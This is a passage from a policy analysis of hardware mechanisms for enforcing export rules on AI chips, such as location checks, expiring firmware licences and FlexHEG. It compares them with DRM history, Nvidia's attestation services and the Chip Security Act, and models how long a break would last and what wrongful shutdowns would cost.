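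Ansari says that this hardware version requires R&D. Licensing that builds on the security features of today's chips is possible in the near term, but making it withstand a government with physical access to the chips also requires R&D.

### A module that can block the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date. It could also require a current licence.

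CNAS wants this to leave users with "no choice but to update" when someone finds a flaw. Unlike an unpatched SGX machine, a chip without the update would stop working. But an offline chip cannot detect that a newer version exists. The regulator could solve this by putting a minimum version number in each new licence, so an owner who skipped the update could not use the licence.

The module is also the part that an attacker would most want to break, and nothing else on the chip would force an owner to repair it. CNAS acknowledges that companies don't usually design their commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It suggests starting with licences in firmware, then making chips that show inspectors evidence of tampering, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. It estimates that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18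 months to four years. Ansari adds four years for the chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

### Rules that governments could change later

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure, between the AI chip and everything else. All instructions and data would pass through it, so it could count the chip's calculations or record which data a developer used for training. Opening the enclosure would erase its secrets and could disable the chip permanently.

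The rules would be software, so governments could agree on a simple limit now and replace it later. To stop one government from controlling everyone's chips, the designers suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments for some operations. This would also make a stolen key less damaging. If five governments took part and any three could approve a change, a thief with one government's key could not approve a change alone, and the other four governments could approve an update that revoked the stolen key. If all five had to agree, no repair could be approved after one government lost its key.

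Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when a government doesn't respond. The rest of FlexHEG needs research and development. Its designers are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but warn that early versions may be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

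### Which repair fits which part

| | Root key | Device key | Updatable code | Fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Manufacturer's key for signing chips' certificates | Key that signs the chip's replies | Firmware and the landmarks' software | Circuits that store the device key |
| Licence in firmware | Regulator's key for signing licences | Chip's own identity | Firmware that checks licences and counts use | Boot ROM and secure memory |
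| CNAS security module | Keys for signing firmware and licences | Chip's own identity | Firmware that the module checks | The module's circuits |
| FlexHEG | Governments' keys for approving rules | Key inside the guarantee processor | The rules and the software that applies them | Guarantee processor and its enclosure |
| **Repair if the part fails** | Replace the secret, if the chips or landmarks can accept a new one | Exclude the device | Patch the code | Replace the hardware, unless a patch can work around the flaw |

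Losing a root key would do less harm to a location check than it did to HDCP, whose master key let anyone compute the keys of real devices. A thief with the manufacturer's signing key could invent chips that appeared to be in Singapore, but the thief couldn't impersonate real chips. The manufacturer could then sign new certificates for all the chips in its records, and the landmarks could reject the old certificates. If the records were complete, nobody would have to touch the chips.

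A stolen licence-signing key is much harder to replace because the thief could license any chip. If licensing is implemented in firmware, an update could make chips trust a different key. But owners who benefited from the thief's licences would not install it, and the regulator could not wait for those licences to expire because the thief could renew them. With Petrie's hardwired blocks, even a cooperative owner would have to buy a new chip. The theft of a firmware-signing key would be worse, since the thief could sign firmware that ignored the rules.

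If an attacker extracts one chip's device key, the regulator can reject that key or stop issuing licences for that chip. Against a class break, where one attack works on every chip of the same design, a better repair would be to patch the flaw and give each chip a new key, as Intel does for SGX. Designers would have to build in support for this from the start.

Patches to the code only help if owners install them. A licence that expires can push owners to do so, but not if the flaw lets them skip the licence check. For a location check, the landmarks could check for proof that the chip has been patched, but a chip that failed to provide it would still work.

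Replacing hardware would be very expensive. If an AI chip costs $30,000, replacing 10,000 of them costs $300 million, compared with $100,000 for 10,000 pay television cards at $10 each.

### What Nvidia's chips already do

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have several of these parts. Ansari reports that the factory fuses keys into the H100, that the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and that it can produce attestation reports. Nvidia uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs:

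1. The customer installs a small program on each server. It asks the GPU for measurements of its current state, and the GPU signs them using certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root of trust.
2. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
3. The service compares them with the values Nvidia expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

These checks run daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Customers can use Fleet Intelligence to monitor older Hopper chips, but not to attest them. Hopper chips include the H200, which the American government still lets Nvidia sell to China case by case.

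Nvidia can also revoke a GPU's certificate, and its *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the status of these certificates in real time. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company can also revoke the certificates that authenticate its lists of expected firmware values. This gives Nvidia a way to withdraw its approval of a firmware version. The checker can include a random number in its request for a certificate's status, so that an attacker can't replay an answer from before the revocation.

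Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises a customer whose GPU has a revoked certificate to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. That could be the most expensive of the four repairs for the GPU's owner. Intel's TCB recovery, by contrast, allows a processor to be trusted again after a patch.

Nvidia has taken some precautions against rollback. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use its secure modes that once they install Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, they can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Revocation can still arrive late, as with Intel's DCAP. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers a form of attestation for sites with no outside connection, which uses local copies of the expected values and certificate statuses.

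For confidential computing, Intel recommends checking the GPU together with the server's main processor, which is the dependence that TEE.fail exploited.

None of this stops a GPU from working. When Nvidia first announced the monitoring software, it said the software was optional and could not change how a GPU was configured. It also said its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. A smuggler's GPU still runs at full speed if it fails attestation or if the smuggler never installs the software.

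On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The service will let these customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service judges location partly from communication delays, as the landmark proposals do.

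Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 of the millions of GPUs that Nvidia has sold, and Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date for the requirement. The program runs on a server that the customer controls, so the customer could switch it off. But if the reports suddenly stopped, Nvidia would have a reason to visit, and the company says it will keep checking in person that products are where they should be.

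### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried once before to restrict what buyers did with its chips. In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards because so many people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Nvidia responded with a limiter in the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February. The limiter recognised the calculations used in Ethereum mining and roughly halved their speed, while games ran normally. Nvidia said that changing the driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, would not be enough to remove the limiter, because the driver, the card's firmware and the chip authenticated one another.

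Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter less than three weeks later. A test driver for developers, version 470.05, contained internal code that switched it off in some set-ups. The cards accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia, so miners didn't have to break any of the protection.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies stayed online and Nvidia could not force owners to install a newer version. In May 2021 it began shipping a revised RTX 3060 that didn't work with the faulty driver, and added the limiter to new versions of several other cards. Like Nintendo with the Switch, it repaired only the products it had not yet sold. A card from the first batch could still mine at full speed with the old driver.

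The revised limiter lasted longer. By late summer 2021, mining software had reached about 70 per cent of the cards' full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most models. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, so Nvidia no longer had a reason to fix the limiter.

The limiter was harder to enforce than a licence would be, because it had to recognise one kind of calculation and let everything else through. Miners could try to disguise their work, which wouldn't help against a licence that covers all calculations. The faulty driver is a more worrying precedent, because a manufacturer could also accidentally sign firmware without the licence check. It would then have to make every chip reject that version, and owners who wanted to avoid the licence would already have installed it.

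### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips that companies export. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

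On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill. As of 4 December, the Act had not become law.

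*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main parts of the March version. The Commerce Department would have to require one of several basic mechanisms, such as signal-based location checks or periodic inspections, within a year. The original bill allowed only 180 days. The department would also have two years from the Act's passage to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more to decide whether to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman also objects to "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move smuggled chips elsewhere beforehand.

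The quoted passages mention repair once. Companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but the rules would have to allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism. This provision doesn't require anyone to install patches, and it sets no date after which a chip with a known flaw would fail the check.

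The requirement for stronger mechanisms would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a data centre abroad could therefore keep its old mechanism until it was moved or changed hands. The Commerce Department could fill some of these gaps when it writes the detailed rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)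 summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own. But about two weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require location checks for some of its customers, so it is hard to defend calling the checks "infeasible". It is still fair to call them "untested" against smugglers who control the server and are willing to take the chip apart.

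### The argument over kill switches

Nvidia has been much more hostile to mechanisms that could stop a chip. In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible backdoors in its H20 chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a case against them. Reber argued that hackers or hostile governments could find a way to use a built-in kill switch to shut down computers that other people depend on. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

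CNAS argued in 2024 that on-chip rules don't need secret monitoring or insecure backdoors, and that licences could be open and limited to data-centre chips. That answers the complaint about secrecy but only part of the complaint about security. A thief who stole a licence-signing key could use it to keep chips running but not to turn them off. To turn them off, an attacker would have to stop the regulator from issuing licences until the existing ones expired.

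The length of the licence determines how serious that risk is. Suppose licences last 30 days and chips renew them on different dates. If an attack shuts down the licensing office, the average chip has 15 days left and every chip stops within 30. If the regulator discovers a batch of smuggled chips and refuses to renew their licences, those chips also run for another 15 days on average. Longer licences would give honest owners more time to get through an outage, but they would give smugglers the same extra time.

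## Which lessons carry over to AI chips, premise by premise

Anyone who knows the history of copy protection can make a short argument against asking AI chips to enforce rules:

1. Whoever holds the chip is the adversary.
2. One break will work on every chip.
3. Nobody can repair a chip in the field against its holder's will.
4. The rule will therefore fail when it matters.

All four statements were true of DVD players. AI chips differ from them in several ways, some of which make enforcement harder.

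### Three readings of the track record

Rohlf, who made the comparison with DRM, thinks an on-chip mechanism would have to be "near perfect to provide long term value". He advises assuming that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw in it. He also thinks that putting the mechanism on only some chips would give no protection, because buyers who want to avoid it will get chips without it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues are slightly less severe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best", and cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' features. They expect on-chip mechanisms to have flaws that nobody can repair unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. But they accept that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough.

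Part of their concern is how companies design chips. Extra security can slow a chip down or delay its release, so designers have a commercial reason to leave it out. Nvidia's AI chips had no separate region used only for security, although such a region would be simpler to protect. Nvidia also had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. A smuggler would gain far more from a flaw that unlocked 10,000 smuggled chips worth $30,000 each.

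CNAS is more hopeful, largely because of the iPhone. In a passage that Baker and colleagues quote, it says that people commonly removed Apple's software restrictions in the early to mid-2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update.

The iPhone's record has since become a little worse. In June 2026 a company called Paradigm Shift disclosed an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which are in phones from 2018 and 2019. Apple can't patch it, so the fix "comes in a new handset" (Page 2026, *Researchers drop checkm8-style BootROM exploit for A12 and A13 iPhones*).

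The flaw became public about seven years after the phones went on sale. If AI chips held out that long, many would be out of service by then. But according to *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (Belic, 2026), the company that published the attack sells hacking tools to government agencies. Such a company has good reason to keep a flaw secret while its customers can use it, so governments may have known about this one much earlier. The iPhone is good evidence that a determined manufacturer can keep hobbyists out for years, but weak evidence that it can keep states out.

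### Who holds the chip

The holder of an AI chip isn't always an adversary. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A cloud company in Malaysia that hopes to buy more Nvidia chips next year has little reason to attack the ones it has. A company that secretly lends chips to a banned customer might attack them if it thought nobody would notice. A government using smuggled chips on its own territory may not care whether its attacks are noticed.

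Protection that works against one of these holders can fail against another. A seal that reveals tampering deters the secretive company if inspectors might visit, but it won't deter the government. Ansari makes a similar distinction based on resources. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for software flaws, while well-funded groups could also physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits.

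Film studios had to guard against even a single cracked player, because its owner could supply copies of films to everyone else. A cracked AI chip provides extra computation only to whoever has it. If one data centre cheats and keeps its method secret, the rule still holds at the others.

Mutual distrust makes the AI case harder. Copy protection works even if viewers distrust the studio, but a government that signs a treaty enforced by chips also has to trust the company that designed them. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this dependence on the manufacturer among the serious limitations of current designs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes hardware auditability, the ability to check what is inside a chip, as probably the biggest problem. A government that suspects a backdoor might refuse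 a security patch even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

### How far one break spreads

Rohlf suggests avoiding a class break by having each chip derive its own key from tiny variations in its circuits. An attacker might then need custom equipment and have to repeat the work on every chip.

Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that a state tampers with the design or the factory and gives a whole production run the same hidden flaw. That would be a class break before the first chip was sold, and giving each chip its own key would not prevent it.

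An attack that has to be repeated on every chip can still be worthwhile. Suppose unlocking a $30,000 chip takes $2,000 of work. A buyer who can't get chips legally would probably pay that. But if a protective enclosure destroys the chip in half the attempts, each working chip costs the attacker ($30,000 + $2,000) ÷ 0.5 = $64,000 on average.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, goes further than this and requires every attempt to bypass the rules to leave the chip permanently unusable. It suggests nanothermite, which burns at very high temperatures, as one way to do this. The memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted effort. In April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

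The number of chips an attacker has to break also depends on the rule. One broken Blu-ray player is enough to copy a film for the whole world. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses to train a model. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), violating a rule on training would require a large number of compromised chips, while a few would be enough to violate a rule on fine-tuning or running a finished model. The comparison with DRM therefore fits rules about finished models much better than rules about training.

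### What the chip still needs from the issuer

A rule-maker can force a repair on an unwilling owner only by withholding something the owner needs, such as new films for a Blu-ray player or access to an online game's servers. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter in a security textbook, notes that gaming platforms use techniques very similar to DRM against aimbots, programs that aim a player's weapon automatically. A platform that catches a player cheating can cut off their server access, which makes the online game useless to them.

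An AI chip needs much less, because once its owner has working firmware and drivers, it can run the same software until it wears out. The owner may want better drivers, technical support or next year's chips, which gives Nvidia some influence over a cloud company that plans to keep buying from it. Someone with smuggled chips can do without all of these. An expiring licence gives the owner a reason to come back for a new one, provided the chip really stops working without it.

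The Chip Security Act wouldn't require such a licence. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage the group quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip's functions. A chip that failed the location check could keep working, so officials would have to find it and deal with it in person.

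That is more realistic for AI chips than it was for Blu-ray players in millions of living rooms. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Most are in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. If an inspector finds a chip with old firmware, they can have it patched while they watch, or take it away.

Inspectors also don't have to examine every chip. Suppose someone has tampered with 1,000 chips out of 100,000, and inspectors choose 300 at random. Their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the cheat needed only ten chips, the chance would be just 3 per cent, so inspection also works better for rules on training. These figures assume that tampering leaves visible evidence and that the owner has declared all the chips.

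### How long a break lasts

An example with invented numbers shows the value of expiry. An operator has 100,000 new chips that will last 60 months, and an attacker breaks the protection on all of them in month 0. The regulator takes 6 months to notice, and the manufacturer needs another 2 months to write a patch. Each licence lasts 3 months. Exposure is the number of chip-months (one chip running for one month) during which the operator can break the rule.

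Suppose the attacker can only forge attestation, so that chips in China appear to be in Singapore. The chips still need licences. From month 8, the regulator renews a licence only if the chip proves that it has the patch. The last licence issued without this proof expires in month 11, so exposure is at most 100,000 × 11, or 1.1 million chip-months. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average chip stops after 9.5 months and exposure is 950,000 chip-months.

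This only works if the patch lets the regulator tell patched chips from unpatched ones. After an attack like TEE.fail, no patch could do that, so the regulator would have to refuse licences for every chip of that model or send inspectors.

Now suppose the attacker can make the chips skip the licence check, or has stolen the key that signs licences and can issue as many as the operator wants. The operator then has no reason to install the patch, because no expiring licence will stop the chips. Exposure could reach 100,000 chips × 60 months, or 6 million chip-months.

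Inspection and replacement can reduce that figure:

| What happens after the licence check fails | Calculation | Chip-months |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip runs for its full life | 100,000 × 60 | 6 million |
| The operator scraps the chips after 36 months | 100,000 × 36 | 3.6 million |
| Inspectors deal with every chip between months 8 and 20 | 100,000 × 14 | 1.4 million |
| Inspectors do the same, but the operator has hidden 20,000 chips | 80,000 × 14 + 20,000 × 60 | 2.32 million |
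| The operator hides 20,000 chips but scraps them after 36 months | 80,000 × 14 + 20,000 × 36 | 1.84 million |

The inspectors work at a steady pace, so they reach the average chip in month 14. Inspection reduces exposure the most, but the hidden chips account for more than half of what remains. Replacement helps only if the new chips have a corrected design and the operator destroys the old ones, because a chip sold second-hand keeps running.

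If the licence check holds, early detection matters more than short licences. Shortening the licences from three months to one would save at most 200,000 chip-months, while noticing the break after 24 months instead of 6 would add 1.8 million. Six months may be optimistic, because the hobbyists who broke AACS posted their keys on a public forum, but a government that broke an AI chip would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

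### When partial enforcement is enough

A studio can't recover a leaked film, but stopping a chip in month 11 still prevents the work it would have done in months 12 to 60. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims only that firmware limits would reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, and would support export controls without replacing them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) also presents firmware licences as a partial solution.

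But people can copy what the chips produce. Training a model on 100,000 chips for three months would take 300,000 chip-months, so even the 1.1 million in the better case would be enough to train three. Stopping the chips in month 11 would therefore be too late to prevent one dangerous model, and if the developer released that model for anyone to download, nobody could recall it, as Ansari points out. If the regulator instead wanted to limit a rival's total computing power over five years, stopping the chips then would cut the exposure by about 82 per cent, from 6 million chip-months to 1.1 million.

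Chips also don't have to enforce the rule alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an international agreement, including security features in the chips, external monitoring devices, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. If three of these each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 2.7 per cent of the time.

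*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain company Flashbots, questions whether the history of broken enclaves predicts how secure future ones will be. It attributes many of the breaks to weak demand for high security, citing the freshness checks that Intel dropped from SGX.

This is partly true, though the post probably makes the remedy sound too easy, given the size of today's memories. Buyers of AI chips also care a lot about speed, so demand for stronger security would probably have to come from governments. CNAS suggested that chip companies be promised access to export markets if they build in specified security features.

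### Design lessons and what they cost

No single secret should be enough to license every chip. The publication of one secret matrix ended control over HDCP devices, and researchers twice extracted the key shared by the whole SECRET network. The three-of-five approval described for FlexHEG could also govern the signing of licences for AI chips. If each of the five bodies has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three keys is about 0.1 per cent. But if all five use the same flawed equipment, one attack could expose all their keys. Licensing would also stop if three bodies were unavailable or refused to sign.

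Each chip also needs its own key, so that the regulator can exclude one without stopping the rest. AACS's tree could exclude a single hardware player, and Intel's DCAP can exclude a single server. As with DCAP, owners would lose some privacy, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use careless designs for surveillance. The regulator would also need accurate records of who owns each chip.

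Permission to run an AI chip at full speed should lapse unless someone renews it. The chip itself has to enforce this by slowing down or stopping when it has no current licence. An expiry date alone isn't enough, since PCs kept starting after Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expired. Under this system, honest owners depend on the licensing office staying open and treating them fairly.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reduce that dependence in a treaty between rival states. Each country would use a small number of its own chips to approve licences for the rest, while the other side monitored those chips. The other side would know about every licence but could not veto any. Spare approving chips, kept in secure places, would protect against sabotage. This removes most of the danger of a foreign shutdown, but the other side could no longer stop a country from cheating by blocking its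 licences.

Rollback protection is necessary for any rule that might change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it critical for rules enforced through firmware. Nvidia's mining limiter failed on early cards because owners could keep using a faulty official driver. But rollback protection also prevents an owner from returning to the previous version if an update causes crashes, so the manufacturer has to test each update carefully and correct mistakes quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that firmware updates would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer, so regulators should have a contract for that help before the chips go on sale.

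Before then, they should also agree on a recovery plan with a deadline for patching. CyberLink and Intel both kept accepting unpatched machines for long periods rather than cut off customers. The plan can also cover who declares a break and who pays if a patch isn't possible. Some honest owners will miss a fixed deadline because their updates fail, so the plan needs exceptions, which cheats will try to use.

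The plan also needs money. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Replacement would be cheaper if the part most likely to fail were separate from the chip, as pay television's smart cards were separate from the receiver. If a separate enforcement device cost $1,000, replacing 100,000 of them would cost $100 million, compared with $3 billion for the same number of H100s. Baker and colleagues think some external monitoring devices could work with existing chips, though nobody has yet solved all the technical problems.

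Finally, designers have to plan for physical attacks. TEE.fail and DDRop used cheap equipment to defeat products whose makers had declared such attacks out of scope. That exclusion would make little sense for AI chips, because a smuggler has physical access to the chip. Proper protection takes up space and power, and Ansari doubts that the small security blocks in Petrie's hardware design have enough room for defences against power measurements and deliberately induced errors. Ansari recommends making tampering detectable rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. That is easier to build, but it requires governments to let inspectors in.

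### When the regulator is wrong

A system that can stop a smuggler's chips can also stop a lawful owner's by mistake. A company with 10,000 chips on three-month licences would need 40,000 renewals a year. If one renewal in a thousand failed, 40 chips would stop each year, or almost one a week. When thousands of chips work on a single calculation, losing one can interrupt the others. Renewing early would give the company time to correct most of these errors.

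The regulator could also do harm by reacting to a real break too quickly. In the earlier example, it could stop renewing licences when it noticed the attack in month 6, rather than wait for the patch in month 8. Cheats would lose their chips two months earlier. But if all the owners were honest, two-thirds of the chips' licences would expire before the patch arrived, and the owners would lose about 67,000 chip-months of use in total. A $30,000 chip that lasts 60 months costs $500 a month, so the idle time would cost the owners about $33 million, not counting their customers' losses.

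Some mistakes would be permanent. The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo suggests a self-destruct mechanism that triggers when its power fails, so that an attacker can't disable it by cutting the power. An honest owner could also lose a chip if its backup battery failed during shipping.

Deliberate abuse is a different problem, because better engineering can't settle when a regulator is right to refuse a licence. In a trade dispute, for example, a government could stop renewing licences for another country's hospitals and universities. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes kill switches, and the company had a commercial interest in doing so, but others share the concern. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets a few chip-producing countries disable other states' computers, and points out that the International Atomic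 Energy Agency has no power to shut down a nuclear facility remotely.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would control the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Requiring several states to approve a refusal would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to a real theft. Regulators could also limit the harm from wrongful refusals by slowing a chip before stopping it, hearing appeals quickly and paying compensation.

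Regulators have a practical reason to offer these safeguards. If a wrongful shutdown persuaded buyers to switch to chips without the mechanism, regulators would have no way to reach those chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chips and warns that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors will have. China was already planning new chip factories in 2024, when Rohlf noted that it had signalled plans for more than 18 semiconductor projects that year.
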